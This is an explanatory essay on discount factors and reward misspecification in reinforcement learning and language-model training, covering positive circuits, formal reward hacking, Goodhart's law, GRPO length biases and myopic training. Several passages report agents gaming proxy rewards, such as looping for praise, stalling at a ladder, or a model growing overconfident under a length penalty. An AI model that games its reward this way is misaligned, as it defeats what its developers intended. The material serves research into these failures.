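A robot that looks two steps ahead can't see the prize from the start, so it leaves if it plans with the task's rewards. With the altered rewards, it goes down the corridor. But when a robot that looks three steps ahead is one move from the prize, taking the prize earns 12 altered points, while stepping back and then moving right twice earns 14. It steps back, returns, and faces the same choice again, so it never finishes.

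The discount factor is also part of the agent's objective, so a designer can search for the best gamma in the same way. For a robot with unlimited foresight and the task's own rewards, any gamma above about 0.46 makes the prize the better choice. With the altered rewards, taking the prize immediately beats stepping back only if

$$12 > 2\gamma + 12\gamma^2, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \gamma < 0.92$$

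The best discount factor therefore depends on the reward the agent receives. A discount factor of 0.99 suits the original rewards but makes the agent loop endlessly with the altered ones.

### Agents that learn from praise

Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, found this kind of loop when people supplied the rewards. A trainer watched an agent and pressed one key to reward it and another to punish it. The agent built a model of the trainer's rewards and planned to maximise their discounted sum. Knox and Stone asked which discount factor would make the agent do what the trainer intended. They told the trainers what to teach and measured success by whether the agent reached the goal, so the results do not rely on trainers' own ratings.

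Trainers recruited online taught agents to navigate a maze with 30 squares, where the shortest route to the goal took 19 moves. Each agent used a discount factor of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. Training stopped once the agent had reached the goal five times, or after 300 steps. The maze was small enough for the agent to plan almost perfectly for the rewards it had learned, so poor planning is unlikely to explain its failures.

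When reaching the goal ended the episode, success fell as the discount rose. A discount of 0 gave the best results, significantly better than 0.9 or 1, though not significantly better than 0.7. The experiment had only 42 trainers, so it could not have detected a small difference between 0 and 0.7.

Trainers tend to give more reward than punishment. In data from two earlier experiments, 45 of 46 trainers did so, including some whose agents could barely play the game. A loop of moves that earns more reward than punishment acts like a bonus for each step a robot stays upright. With a high gamma, repeating the loop forever can be worth more than reaching the goal. Knox and Stone call such loops *positive circuits* and found at least one in 35 of the 42 reward models the agents had learned.

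They saw a similar pattern in a task where a car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. They took 19 reward models from an earlier study and trained agents on each with various discounts. With a discount of 1, all 19 led to the worst possible performance, and with 0.99, 18 did. As the discount rose, the agents collected more of the predicted human reward but got worse at the task. In the earlier study, the trainers had taught agents that maximized only immediate reward, which may have influenced how the trainers used the keys. The maze experiment avoided this problem because each trainer taught an agent with the discount being tested.

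Knox and Stone then turned the maze into a continuing task. When the agent reached the goal, it returned to the start and kept collecting rewards, so finishing no longer prevented it from receiving future praise. Success was similar at every discount factor below 1 and highest at 0.99, though not significantly so.

The higher discount also helped agents adapt when the maze changed, which the success rate did not measure. Knox and Stone blocked the usual route of agents that had learned to reach the goal. With a discount of 0.99, 9 of 19 agents still found the goal, compared with 1 of 14 at 0.9 and none at 0 or 0.7. The agents trained at 0.99 had apparently learned something about where the goal was, whereas the others had mostly learned which moves the trainer liked. A discount of 0 was a good choice for the episodic maze, but it required the trainer to teach every move.

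### Hackable objectives

Most training objectives will rank at least some policies differently from the score. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave this disagreement a formal definition. Write $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ for the expected returns of policy $\pi$ under two reward functions. The pair is *hackable* within a set of policies if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

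$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

A proxy is hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. Suppose an owner wants a robot to clean three rooms and values them equally. If the robot's only choice is which rooms to clean, a proxy that gives 1 point each for the attic and bedroom, and nothing for the kitchen, is not hackable, because it never scores cleaning fewer rooms above cleaning more. A proxy that gives points only for the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms.

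Skalse and colleagues proved that unhackable pairs of reward functions are very rare when the agent can choose its actions at random with any probabilities. Two reward functions are then unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order, or if one of them gives all policies the same value. With a finite set of policies, other unhackable pairs always exist.

The definition compares two reward functions under the same discount, so it must be extended to compare objectives with different discounts. This is simple when the task has a maximum length and the state includes a clock. Dividing each reward by its discount weight, as in Tessler and Mannor's two-step example, expresses the score as a discounted return. The two objectives then differ only in their rewards, so the theorem applies.

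If the only reward comes at a fixed final step, the discounted return is the score multiplied by a constant, so both rank all policies in the same order. If rewards can arrive at different times, the two usually rank some policies differently. Suppose reaching a goal gives 1 point. A risky route reaches it in 10 steps with 90% probability, while a safe route always reaches it in 50. The safe route has the higher score, 1 compared with 0.9. With a gamma of 0.99, however, the risky route has a discounted return of 0.81 and the safe route only 0.61.

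By this definition, nearly every use of discounting on such tasks is hackable, so a researcher can't use it to identify the harmful ones. If a third route reached the goal in 10 steps every time, it would be best under both objectives, and an agent that found it would lose nothing from discounting. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is conservative, since it includes no assumption about which policies the agent will reach during training.

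### Why a proxy can help and then harm

*Goodhart's law* is the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In reinforcement learning, it predicts that training on a proxy will first raise the true return and then lower it. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains this geometrically.

A policy's *occupancy measure* lists how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. The expected return is the sum of each frequency times its reward. In a finite task, the possible occupancy measures form a solid with flat faces, and each reward function gives a direction through it. Training on a proxy reward moves the policy in the proxy's direction, and the true return rises too as long as this direction is less than 90 degrees from the true reward's. When the policy reaches a face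 of the solid, it has to move along that face, and the new direction may lower the true return even while the proxy return still rises.

Suppose a robot can vacuum for up to one hour and polish floors for up to three. The proxy gives 1 point for an hour of either. The owner values an hour of vacuuming at 2 points but an hour of polishing at −1, because it makes the floors slippery. Training first increases both activities equally. When the robot does an hour of each, the proxy is 2 and the true value is 1. Vacuuming has now reached its limit, so only more polishing can raise the proxy. When the robot polishes for three hours, the proxy is 4 but the true value has fallen to −1.

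Karwowski and colleagues derived a rule for stopping before this can happen. The designer must know that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most some value $\theta$. Training stops when

$$\frac{\text{increase in proxy return}}{\text{distance moved}} < \sin(\theta) \times \text{length of the proxy's reward vector}$$

For the robot, the proxy's vector is (1, 1), which has a length of 1.41. The true reward is (2, −1), at an angle of about 72 degrees, so the threshold is 1.34. The proxy rises by 1.41 per unit of distance at first, then by 1 once vacuuming reaches its limit and the robot can only add polishing. The rule stops training at that point because 1 is below the threshold. If the designer knew that the angle was at most 40 degrees, the threshold would be 0.91 and training would continue. That would be safe, because a reward so close to the proxy can't penalise polishing.

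In Karwowski and colleagues' experiments on grid worlds and other small tasks, the true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. They generated the rewards at random, so we can't infer from this figure how often proxies designed by people will fail. The stopping rule prevented every such fall, but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the task. Karwowski and colleagues also report smaller falls for short-sighted agents, but they used the same discount for the proxy and the true return, so their experiments don't measure the harm from discounting itself.

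One reader of the blog post *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced the paper, argued that most real failures occur because a proxy that works in familiar situations stops working in new ones. For example, when the British offered a bounty for dead snakes, people began to farm snakes, and the number of dead snakes was no longer a good indication of the number in the wild. A contributor to the paper replied that the paper's angle between two rewards covers all states and actions, so rewards that look close on familiar behaviour can still be far apart by this measure. That answers the mathematical point but makes the rule hard to use, because a designer rarely knows how a proxy will behave in situations that haven't occurred.

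The other objection was that the rule would often stop training too early to be useful, since early training usually also helps some undesirable goals. An agent learning to run right in a Mario game would at first also fall into more pits. A tight limit on the angle can exclude a reward for falling into pits, but the designer needs good evidence for that limit.

### Rewarding steps that lead to the goal

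In the corridor, the altered reward paid the robot for making progress, which had no value of its own. Marklund and colleagues study this error in general. A state's reward measures how good it is in itself, while its value also includes what it is likely to lead to. A proxy *conflates* the two if, after rescaling and adding a constant, it equals

$$(1-\beta)\, r + \beta\, V_*$$

where $r$ is the true reward, $V_*$ is the value under the best policy, and $\beta$ is the degree of conflation, above 0 and at most 1.

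Their main example is a continuing task with three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state with zero reward, and each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability $\varepsilon$. A successful attempt takes it to an intermediate state, where it loses 1 point. From there, it can stay or move on to the goal, which gives $M$ points and leads back to the common state. With $M = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the best policy always moves on and averages 0.97 points per step.

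Suppose the proxy gives 5 points in the intermediate state instead of subtracting 1. Staying there forever earns 5 proxy points per step, while moving on averages only about 1, because the agent then has to wait a long time in the common state. The best policy under the proxy therefore stays and loses 1 true point per step, the lowest average possible. Marklund and colleagues proved that for any fixed degree of conflation, however small, this happens once $M$ is large enough and $\varepsilon$ small enough. With the numbers here, a $\beta$ of just over 2% is enough.

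Their results use average reward, with no discounting, so the effect of gamma needs a separate calculation. Let the proxy pay $b$ in the intermediate state, $c$ at the goal and nothing in the common state. For an agent in the intermediate state, the two options are worth

$$\text{stay forever: } \frac{b}{1-\gamma} \qquad\qquad \text{always move on: } \frac{b + \gamma c}{1-\gamma^2 k}, \quad k = \frac{\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma+\gamma\varepsilon}$$

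The factor $k$ accounts for the wait in the common state. The table gives the discount at which the two options are equal:

| Degree of conflation | Proxy reward in the intermediate state | The agent moves on if gamma is below about |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 1.5 | 0.995 |
| 5% | 3.9 | 0.970 |
| 10% | 8.8 | 0.92 |
| 50% | 48.0 | 0.52 |

A lower discount factor makes the agent less sensitive to the error because it limits how much the agent can gain by repeatedly collecting the same small reward. With 5% conflation, an agent trained at 0.95 behaves perfectly, while one trained at 0.99 behaves as badly as possible. Similarly, in the episodic maze, short-sighted agents coped better with the trainers' generous rewards. A low discount factor helps here because the goal is only one step away. If a large reward takes many steps to reach, as in the two-loop task, a low discount factor can make the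 agent choose the wrong policy.

Designers can easily mistake value for reward when they learn a reward function from people's choices. The usual method shows people pairs of short clips and assumes that they prefer the clip with more reward. People may instead prefer the clip that ends in a more promising position. Marklund and colleagues proved that if people compare single steps in this way, the method learns the value function instead of the reward. This error would depend on how far ahead people look, because with a discount factor of 0 a state's value is just its reward.

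Marklund and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. An agent with a learned reward function stopped at the top of the ladder and stayed there. In his lecture notes *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) suggests scoring each clip by its rewards plus the value of the state where it ends, and learning both rewards and values from people's choices. This could separate reward from value, but Marklund and colleagues warn that perfect separation may be too difficult.

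### Would better optimisation still raise the score?

A different training objective is a useful tool as long as getting better at it also raises the score, and a misspecification once further improvement lowers the score. A researcher can test this by keeping the objective fixed, improving the agent with more data or planning, and recording both the training return and the score.

Knox and Stone made such a comparison by replacing their near-perfect planner with a weaker one that mainly updated its predictions for squares near the agent, while keeping the discount at 0.99. In the continuing maze, the weaker planner did much worse. In an episodic maze with a pit that also ended the episode, the weaker planner was significantly more likely to reach the goal ten times. They suspect this was because it was less able to find the positive circuits. The experiment had only about 15 trainers per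 group, but it shows that the same discount can be a useful tool in one version of a task and a misspecification in another.

The same test applies to training with a low discount factor on an undiscounted task. In Freeway, discounting favours faster crossings, which also raise the score, so an agent that achieves a higher discounted return should usually score higher. In TimedTSP, the agent with the highest discounted return had the lowest score, so more training on the same objective would be unlikely to help.

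Sometimes a small change to the reward keeps its benefit and removes the danger. In the corridor, the designer could subtract 2 points for every move to the left as well as adding 2 for every move to the right. Stepping back and returning then earns nothing extra, and the robot reaches the prize however far ahead it looks. Ng, Harada and Russell generalized this idea in 1999. In their method, the designer assigns a number $\Phi(s)$ to each state and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. This speeds up learning without changing which policies are best.

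Testing covers only the levels of optimisation that the researcher tries. With the original altered rewards, the corridor robot scores 10 when it looks one or two steps ahead but 0 when it looks three steps ahead, so testing only the first two settings would not reveal the failure.

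## What takes the place of the discount factor in training language models?

Developers who train language models with reinforcement learning usually don't discount rewards. A model writes its answer in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual set-up, in which each token is one step. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the action is the next token. The episode ends when the model produces an end marker or reaches a maximum length. The reward is normally zero until the end, when the model receives a single reward. This could be 1 for a correct answer to a maths problem and 0 for a wrong one, or a rating from a *reward model*, a network that predicts which answers people prefer.

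Yang and colleagues found that nearly all training frameworks set the discount factor, gamma, to 1. Every answer has a finite length, so the sum of rewards stays finite, and the return from every token equals the final reward. On a maths test, the expected return is the share of problems that the model gets right at the first attempt, so training and evaluation use the same discount factor. Training can still depart from the score because of how the algorithm turns the final reward into updates for each token, and because developers add penalties for long answers, which are slow and expensive.

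### Convergence without discounting

Lee and Ryu explain why the usual convergence proofs for policy gradient methods don't simply carry over to a gamma of 1. Without discounting, a small change in the policy can make its value jump, whereas discounting guarantees that the value changes only slightly.

In their example, an agent can wait in a state without losing points or leave it and lose 1 point. Waiting forever is best and gives a total of 0. But an agent that leaves with a probability of 0.001 at each step is certain to leave eventually, so its expected total is −1. The expected total is −1 for any probability above zero and jumps to 0 only when the probability is exactly zero, so a policy gradient method has no gradient to follow towards waiting. With a gamma of 0.99, this agent's expected discounted total would be about −0.09, and lowering the probability further would bring it smoothly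 towards 0.

Value learning has a different problem. Suppose the agent can either wait for 0 points or leave for 1 point. It can still leave after waiting a step, so both actions have a best possible value of 1. An agent with perfectly accurate predictions could therefore wait every time and never collect the point.

Lee and Ryu avoid the jump by considering only policies that give every action a nonzero probability, as the output layer of a language model does. They divide the states into those the agent eventually leaves for good and those it keeps returning to. This division is the same for every such policy. If all totals are finite, the agent can't earn any reward in the states it keeps returning to, so Lee and Ryu can ignore them. The expected number of visits to the other states is finite, and it replaces the discounted count of visits in the gradient formula.

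With this change, they proved that the natural policy gradient converges to the highest total reward that such policies can approach. In the waiting example, that total is still −1, because these policies always give leaving some probability. When no reward is negative, the limit is the best total of any policy. Rewards of 0 for wrong answers and 1 for right answers meet this condition.

The proofs assume a separate set of parameters for each state, which no language model has, and the experiments used two small grid tasks. The examples also require an agent that can wait forever. If answers have a maximum length, the expected reward is a polynomial in the token probabilities, so it changes continuously with them. Lee and Ryu's result therefore matters mainly for theories of arbitrarily long episodes, and it doesn't explain why training works so well on large networks.

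### What a discount below 1 would do

When the only reward comes at the end of an answer, discounting multiplies it by gamma once for every token. At a gamma of 0.99, a correct 1,000-token answer keeps almost none of its reward. At 0.9999, it keeps about 90%, while a correct 10,000-token answer keeps about 37%.

Suppose a model can write 1,000-token answers that are right 70% of the time or 10,000-token answers that are right 95% of the time. At a gamma of 0.9999, the short answers are worth 0.70 × 0.905, or 0.63, and the long ones 0.95 × 0.368, or 0.35. The long answers are better only when gamma exceeds about 0.99997. Very small differences in gamma therefore determine how much accuracy the model should give up for brevity.

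*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* uses this effect deliberately. For a model with success probability $p$ and an average length of $L$ tokens for its successful answers, the discounted return is approximately

$$p\,\big[1 - (1-\gamma)(L-1)\big]$$

when gamma is close enough to 1. The success probability dominates, and length matters mainly as a tie-breaker. The paper proves that, among the most accurate policies, a Blackwell optimal one has the shortest successful answers.

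The researchers tested this on several models from 2024. These are some of the results, with accuracy in percent and length in tokens:

| Model and test | Accuracy, no discount | Accuracy, discounted | Length, no discount | Length, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 91.1 | 91.1 | 218 | 170 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 64.8 | 64.6 | 491 | 385 |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 24.5 | 24.8 | 328 | 258 |
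| Phi-4, AIME 2025 | 14.0 | 19.3 | 1,264 | 800 |
| Phi-4, OlympiadBench | 36.9 | 35.7 | 1,060 | 708 |

Answers became 20% to 40% shorter in these tests with little loss of accuracy. However, for each model and dataset, the researchers reported the value of gamma that gave the shortest answers while matching the undiscounted model's training accuracy. The table therefore shows the effect of a well-chosen gamma. In a separate test with another model, lower values of gamma shortened answers further but could reduce accuracy.

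The discount applied only to the correctness reward and counted only the reasoning tokens. When it counted the whole response, accuracy on GSM8K fell by about 0.5 to 1 percentage points, because the model sometimes left out required formatting or dropped zeros from long numbers. A further penalty kept the model close to a recent copy of itself. Without it, the model could learn to stop early and forget how to reason.

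### Dividing by the length of the answer

Even with gamma at 1, a training formula can favour some lengths over others. *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO) is a widely used method that resembles PPO but has no critic. For each prompt, the model writes a group of $G$ answers. The algorithm compares each answer's reward with the group's average reward $\mu$ and divides the difference by the standard deviation $\sigma$:

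$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Every token in answer $i$ receives this advantage. GRPO then uses PPO's clipped surrogate, but as Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, explain, the original version also divides each answer's contribution by its own length. Leaving out the clipping, and writing $\ell_i$ for the number of tokens and $\rho_{i,t}$ for the probability ratio, the objective is

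$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \frac{1}{\ell_i}\sum_{t=1}^{\ell_i} \rho_{i,t}\,\hat A_i$$

Take a group of two correct and two wrong answers. The average reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the advantages are +1 and −1. Before the division by the size of the group, the weights are:

| Answer | Advantage | Weight of each token |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 1,000 tokens | +1 | +0.001 |
| Correct, 10,000 tokens | +1 | +0.0001 |
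| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −1 | −0.001 |
| Wrong, 10,000 tokens | −1 | −0.0001 |

Each token of the long wrong answer receives a tenth of the penalty that each token of the short one does. The exact gradient of the expected reward would give them equal weight. Dividing by length therefore has the same effect as replacing each answer's advantage with its advantage per token. Wrong answers are penalized less when they are long, and correct answers are rewarded more when they are short. On hard problems, where most answers are wrong, the formula can therefore encourage long wrong answers. Discounting can also make it worthwhile to postpone a final loss, but here the effect occurs even though gamma is 1.

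In 2025, Zichen Liu and colleagues proposed a correction called Dr. GRPO. It removes the division by each answer's length, so that all tokens with the same advantage have the same weight. Dividing by the standard deviation creates a different gap between the loss and the score, and Dr. GRPO removes that division too.

For rewards of 0 and 1, a prompt with success rate $p$ has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. In large groups, dividing by it turns the gradient of $p$ into the gradient of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$. Raising one prompt's success rate from 90% to 100% counts for 0.64, while raising another's from 50% to 60% counts for 0.20. An update that raises the first prompt to 100% and lowers two others from 60% to 50% would improve the training objective but reduce the average score. Without the division, each prompt contributes its success rate to the objective.

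Another method, DAPO, divides by the total number of tokens in the group instead of by the length of each answer. In the example, every token then has a weight of 1/22,000, either positive or negative. Long wrong answers therefore no longer get a smaller penalty per token than short ones in the same group, but tokens still count for less in groups with longer answers.

Removing the bias doesn't by itself make answers short. One of Nohara and colleagues' baselines used DAPO's rule without a length penalty. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way wrote more than 12,000 tokens per answer on the AIME 2024 maths competition and got 19.5% right. With a length penalty, the best version wrote about 6,600 tokens and got 24.7% right. They tested DAPO's rule rather than Dr. GRPO, but Dr. GRPO has no length penalty either.

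### The most accurate length

Nohara and colleagues trained three small models with length penalties of different strengths and tested them on maths problems. They also tested one model on programming tasks. In many cases, accuracy rose with average response length, peaked, and then levelled off or fell. This pattern appeared with three kinds of length penalty. It was weaker for Qwen3-1.7B, whose unpenalised version matched or slightly outperformed the best penalised version.

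They then had each model answer every problem several times. The model's most common answer kept getting more accurate as reasoning length increased, even where the accuracy of single answers had stopped rising. With longer reasoning, individual attempts also differed from the most common answer more often. Suppose 6 of 10 short attempts agree on a wrong answer and 4 are right, while 4 of 10 long attempts are right and the other 6 all give different wrong answers. A single attempt is 40% accurate in both cases, but the most common answer is wrong with short reasoning and right with long reasoning.

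The best length therefore depends on the score. A developer who shows users one answer may want a moderate length, while one who takes a vote among many answers may want a longer one. The largest model had only 4 billion parameters, and the penalties may have changed other things besides length, so the token counts at the peaks aren't reliable targets for larger models.

### Penalties, discounts and rescaled rewards

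A maximum length is the simplest substitute for discounting. Yang and colleagues describe a method called ThinkPrune, which gives no reward to answers above a limit and lowers the limit as training proceeds. Other methods reduce the reward gradually. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, distinguish between penalties that subtract from the reward and those that multiply it. Their own method, GR3, multiplies. If $\ell$ is the length of an answer and $\bar\ell$ is the average length in its group, the new reward is

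$$\hat R = \frac{R}{1 + \alpha\,\ell/\bar\ell}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The table applies different rules to the same invented group of two correct and two wrong answers, which has an average length of 5,500 tokens:

| Rule | Correct, 1,000 tokens | Correct, 10,000 tokens | Wrong, 1,000 tokens | Wrong, 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit of 8,000 tokens | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
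| Subtract 0.00005 per token | 0.95 | 0.50 | −0.05 | −0.50 |
| Gamma of 0.9999 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0 | 0 |
| GR3 with α = 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.52 | 0 | 0 |

Subtracting a length penalty can make giving up the best choice. If the model solves a problem 20% of the time using 10,000 tokens, the expected reward for trying is 0.2 minus a penalty of 0.5, or −0.3, while a useless 100-token answer gets −0.005. With discounting or GR3, a wrong answer gets 0 whatever its length, so even a small chance of success makes trying worthwhile. Li and colleagues found that subtracting a length penalty lowered the task reward at every strength they tried, but the task reward kept rising when they multiplied instead.

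In one comparison, ordinary GRPO scored 41.0% on AIME 2024 with an average of 12,885 tokens. GR3 scored 44.0% with 8,760. A limit of 4,000 tokens cut the average to 3,419 but reduced the score to 32.5%. On the easier MATH500 test, GR3 used fewer than half as many tokens as GRPO and scored slightly higher, 88.7% compared with 87.2%.

GR3 measures length relative to the group, so halving the length of every answer leaves all the rewards unchanged. With a gamma below 1, the same number of extra tokens always reduces the reward by the same percentage. GR3 suits a mixture of easy and hard problems because it doesn't require the same penalty per token for all of them, but for the same reason developers can't use it to set how much each extra token reduces the reward.

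Multiplying also causes problems when rewards are negative. If a reward model gives a bad answer −2, a gamma of 0.9999 turns this into −1.81 after 1,000 tokens and −0.74 after 10,000, so a bad answer scores better the longer it gets. GR3 would have the same problem. Its analysis assumes rewards between 0 and 1, so a developer whose reward model gives negative ratings would have to shift them first.

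GRPO's division by the standard deviation can also turn a tiny length penalty into a large difference in advantage. Suppose all four answers in a group are correct, three with 1,000 tokens and one with 2,000. Without a length penalty, the advantages are all zero. With any gamma slightly below 1, the short answers get +0.58 and the long one gets −1.73, so the update discourages a correct answer. Moving gamma closer to 1 does almost nothing to reduce the pressure to be brief on problems the model always solves, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the discount. Li and colleagues choose GR3's strength so that typical good answers keep a positive advantage, but they acknowledge that no useful setting can guarantee this for every good answer.

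### Discounts for parts of an answer

A single discount for the whole answer can't distinguish useful reasoning from padding. Ai, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *SHAPE*, divide the reasoning into segments and estimate how close the model is to a solution after each one. To do this, they repeatedly make the model stop reasoning and answer at once. The share of correct answers is the *potential* $\Phi$. The discount for a segment depends on its length $L_k$:

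$$\gamma_k = \max\Big(0.9,\ 1 - 0.1\,\frac{L_k}{L_{\text{ref}}}\Big)$$

where $L_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference length that the developer chooses. The advantage of the segment is

$$A_k = R + 0.3\,\big[\gamma_k\,\Phi(s_{k+1}) - \Phi(s_k)\big]$$

Suppose a segment of the reference length raises the potential from 0.5 to 0.6. The term in square brackets is 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.5, or 0.04. For a segment half as long that makes the same progress, the term is 0.07. If the potential stays at 0.9 throughout a segment of the reference length, the term is −0.09. The penalty for padding is therefore largest when the solution is almost finished, and almost zero when the model has made little progress and the potential is near zero.

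The bracket has the form of Ng, Harada and Russell's shaping reward, which leaves the best policy unchanged when its discount matches the task's. Ai and colleagues give up that guarantee so that the model will prefer shorter solutions. They prove a weaker guarantee, that a correct solution always gets a higher total reward than a wrong one.

They compared SHAPE with GRPO on five maths tests. The table gives the average results for each starting model:

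| Starting model | Accuracy, GRPO | Accuracy, SHAPE | Tokens, GRPO | Tokens, SHAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 52.1% | 54.7% | 6,111 | 4,165 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 55.6% | 59.4% | 5,416 | 3,765 |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.4% | 77.5% | 9,650 | 7,404 |

These improvements can't all be due to the discount, because SHAPE also rewards progress during the answer and gives more credit to tokens where the model was uncertain. It needs extra computation to estimate the potentials.

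Gamma can also help to predict length. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Value Model*, train a network called LenVM to estimate how many tokens remain. They assign a reward of $-(1-\gamma)$ to each token, so that with $n$ tokens left the discounted return is

$$-(1-\gamma^n)$$

With a gamma of 0.999, this value is about −0.10 for 100 remaining tokens and −0.63 for 1,000. It always lies between −1 and 0, a convenient range for the network to predict. The training data need no extra labelling, since any finished answer shows how many tokens remained at each point.

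LenVM guides another model's choice of tokens as it generates text, without retraining it. On GSM8K, with answers of about 200 tokens, this kept accuracy at about 63%, while cutting answers off at a limit gave 6%. When a task required an exact length, LenVM raised the score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 30.9 to 64.8 out of 100. Zhang and colleagues suggest also using LenVM in reinforcement learning but leave those experiments to future work.

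Converting LenVM's prediction back into tokens underestimates the average length when the length is uncertain. Suppose an answer is equally likely to need 100 or 3,000 more tokens. The true average is 1,550, but with a gamma of 0.999 the average discounted return corresponds to only about 740 tokens. Discounting compresses long answers more than short ones, so the possibility of a very long answer has too little effect on the estimate.

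### Side effects of a length penalty

A length penalty can change more than the length of an answer. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and a reward model, and subtracted a penalty for each token from the reward. Answers became shorter, as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and became less accurate on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions with open-ended answers. Its accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU didn't change.

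Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the shift. Lamparth and colleagues attribute this to the reward model giving higher scores for several surface features, so that penalising length makes the model rely more on another feature, such as sounding confident. Even with the penalty, the reward is still a proxy that can be hacked. They ran each setting with four random seeds, but on only one small model, and they subtracted the penalty from the reward rather than multiplying the reward. We therefore can't tell whether a discount would have the same effect, particularly with a reward that checks for correct answers. The result is still a reason for developers to measure both length and accuracy on open-ended questions.

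### Turns or tokens

Many language models now act as agents that search the web, run programs or use other tools over many *turns*. In each turn, the model writes a complete message and the environment responds. A developer can count each token or each turn as a step. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Ren, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves that this choice doesn't affect the total reward when gamma is 1. With a lower gamma, the choice can change which behaviour is best.

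Suppose one agent completes a task in 5 turns of 2,000 tokens each and another in 20 turns of 100 tokens each. Both earn 1 point:

| Discount | 5 long turns | 20 short turns |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9999 per token | 0.37 | 0.82 |
| 0.95 per turn | 0.77 | 0.36 |
| None | 1 | 1 |

A discount per token favours agents that write short messages, and a discount per turn favours agents that take fewer turns. On Atari, frame skip creates the same ambiguity about what counts as a step, except that a language model's own output determines how many tokens are in each turn.

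Counting turns can also make learning easier. *Turn-PPO* (2025) points out that the state grows by one token at a time within a message, but by a whole block of text from the environment between messages. It argues that treating both as ordinary token steps adds noise to the critic's training.

Ren and colleagues examined a critic's predictions in 2,048 runs of a search agent, averaging eight turns each. In the median run, differences between turns accounted for 89.5% of the variation in the predictions. The critic therefore changed its predictions mostly when a search result or other response arrived, and much less while the agent was writing. These figures come from a single training run, so other agents may behave differently.

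Their method, MPO, keeps gamma at 1 but applies lambda, the second setting in Schulman and colleagues' method, once per turn. Lambda controls how quickly the influence of later surprises fades when the algorithm estimates an advantage. If lambda is 0.95 and applies to every token, a surprise 1,000 tokens later has almost no direct influence, and information about it has to reach the earlier token through the critic. If lambda applies once per turn, a surprise seven turns later keeps 70% of its influence. Unlike a lower gamma, a lower lambda doesn't make late success worth less.

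MPO then adjusts the credit for individual tokens without changing the average for the turn:

$$A_{\text{token}} = A_{\text{turn}} + \beta\,\big(A_{\text{local}} - \bar A_{\text{local}}\big)$$

Here $A_{\text{local}}$ is an estimate that uses only surprises from the same turn, $\bar A_{\text{local}}$ is its average over the turn, and $\beta$ controls the size of the adjustment. Ren and colleagues report consistent improvements over other methods on search, tool-use and automation tasks, with models of 4 billion and 30 billion parameters. MPO also changes how the policy update weights each turn, so the improvements are a result of the whole method. They are not evidence for discounting, because gamma was 1 throughout.

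Other methods discount by turn. *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025) gives each turn its own reward and multiplies later rewards by gamma once per turn. *VETTA* (2026) uses separate values of gamma and lambda for turns and tokens. Its turn estimate sets the overall credit for a message, and its token estimate adjusts that credit within the message. With separate discounts, a developer can penalise a slow tool call without penalising the reasoning that might make the call unnecessary.

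## Does the training horizon set how far ahead a trained system plans?

A training horizon limits which consequences of an action can affect the updates to an agent's weights. It doesn't by itself determine how far ahead the trained agent will plan, or what it will try to bring about. Language models usually train with a gamma of 1, but their answers and tasks still end, and the question is whether the models will plan beyond that end. Some AI safety researchers hope to make capable systems safer through *myopic training*, which gives an action no credit for rewards beyond a short limit. Others doubt that this would work.

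### Credit, behaviour and aims

Suppose an office robot gets 1 point each evening for plugging itself into its charger, and it is trained with a gamma of 0. The *credit span* of its training, the time over which later events can affect how strongly an action is reinforced, is a single step. Charging has effects beyond that step, because it lets the robot work the next day. With this same credit span, the robot might aim to be plugged in, to get the point, or to be able to work the next day. All three aims lead to the same action every evening, so we can't tell from the training record which one the robot has.

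Changing the situation could reveal whether the robot aims to work tomorrow or to earn points. If the socket is dead but plugging in still earns the point, the robot has a reason to look for another socket only if it aims to work tomorrow. If pressing a button on the wall also earns the point, only a robot that aims at points has a reason to do that instead of plugging in.

Behaviour also didn't match the credit span in Knox and Stone's maze, where agents with a discount of 0 reached a distant goal but apparently hadn't learned to aim at it.

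Those agents used the discount each time they chose a move. Similarly, DQN picks the action with the highest predicted discounted return. With PPO, gamma affects the updates during training, but the finished policy network contains no discount factor and doesn't need the critic to choose actions, so it must have learned any time preference it has.

### What counts as an episode

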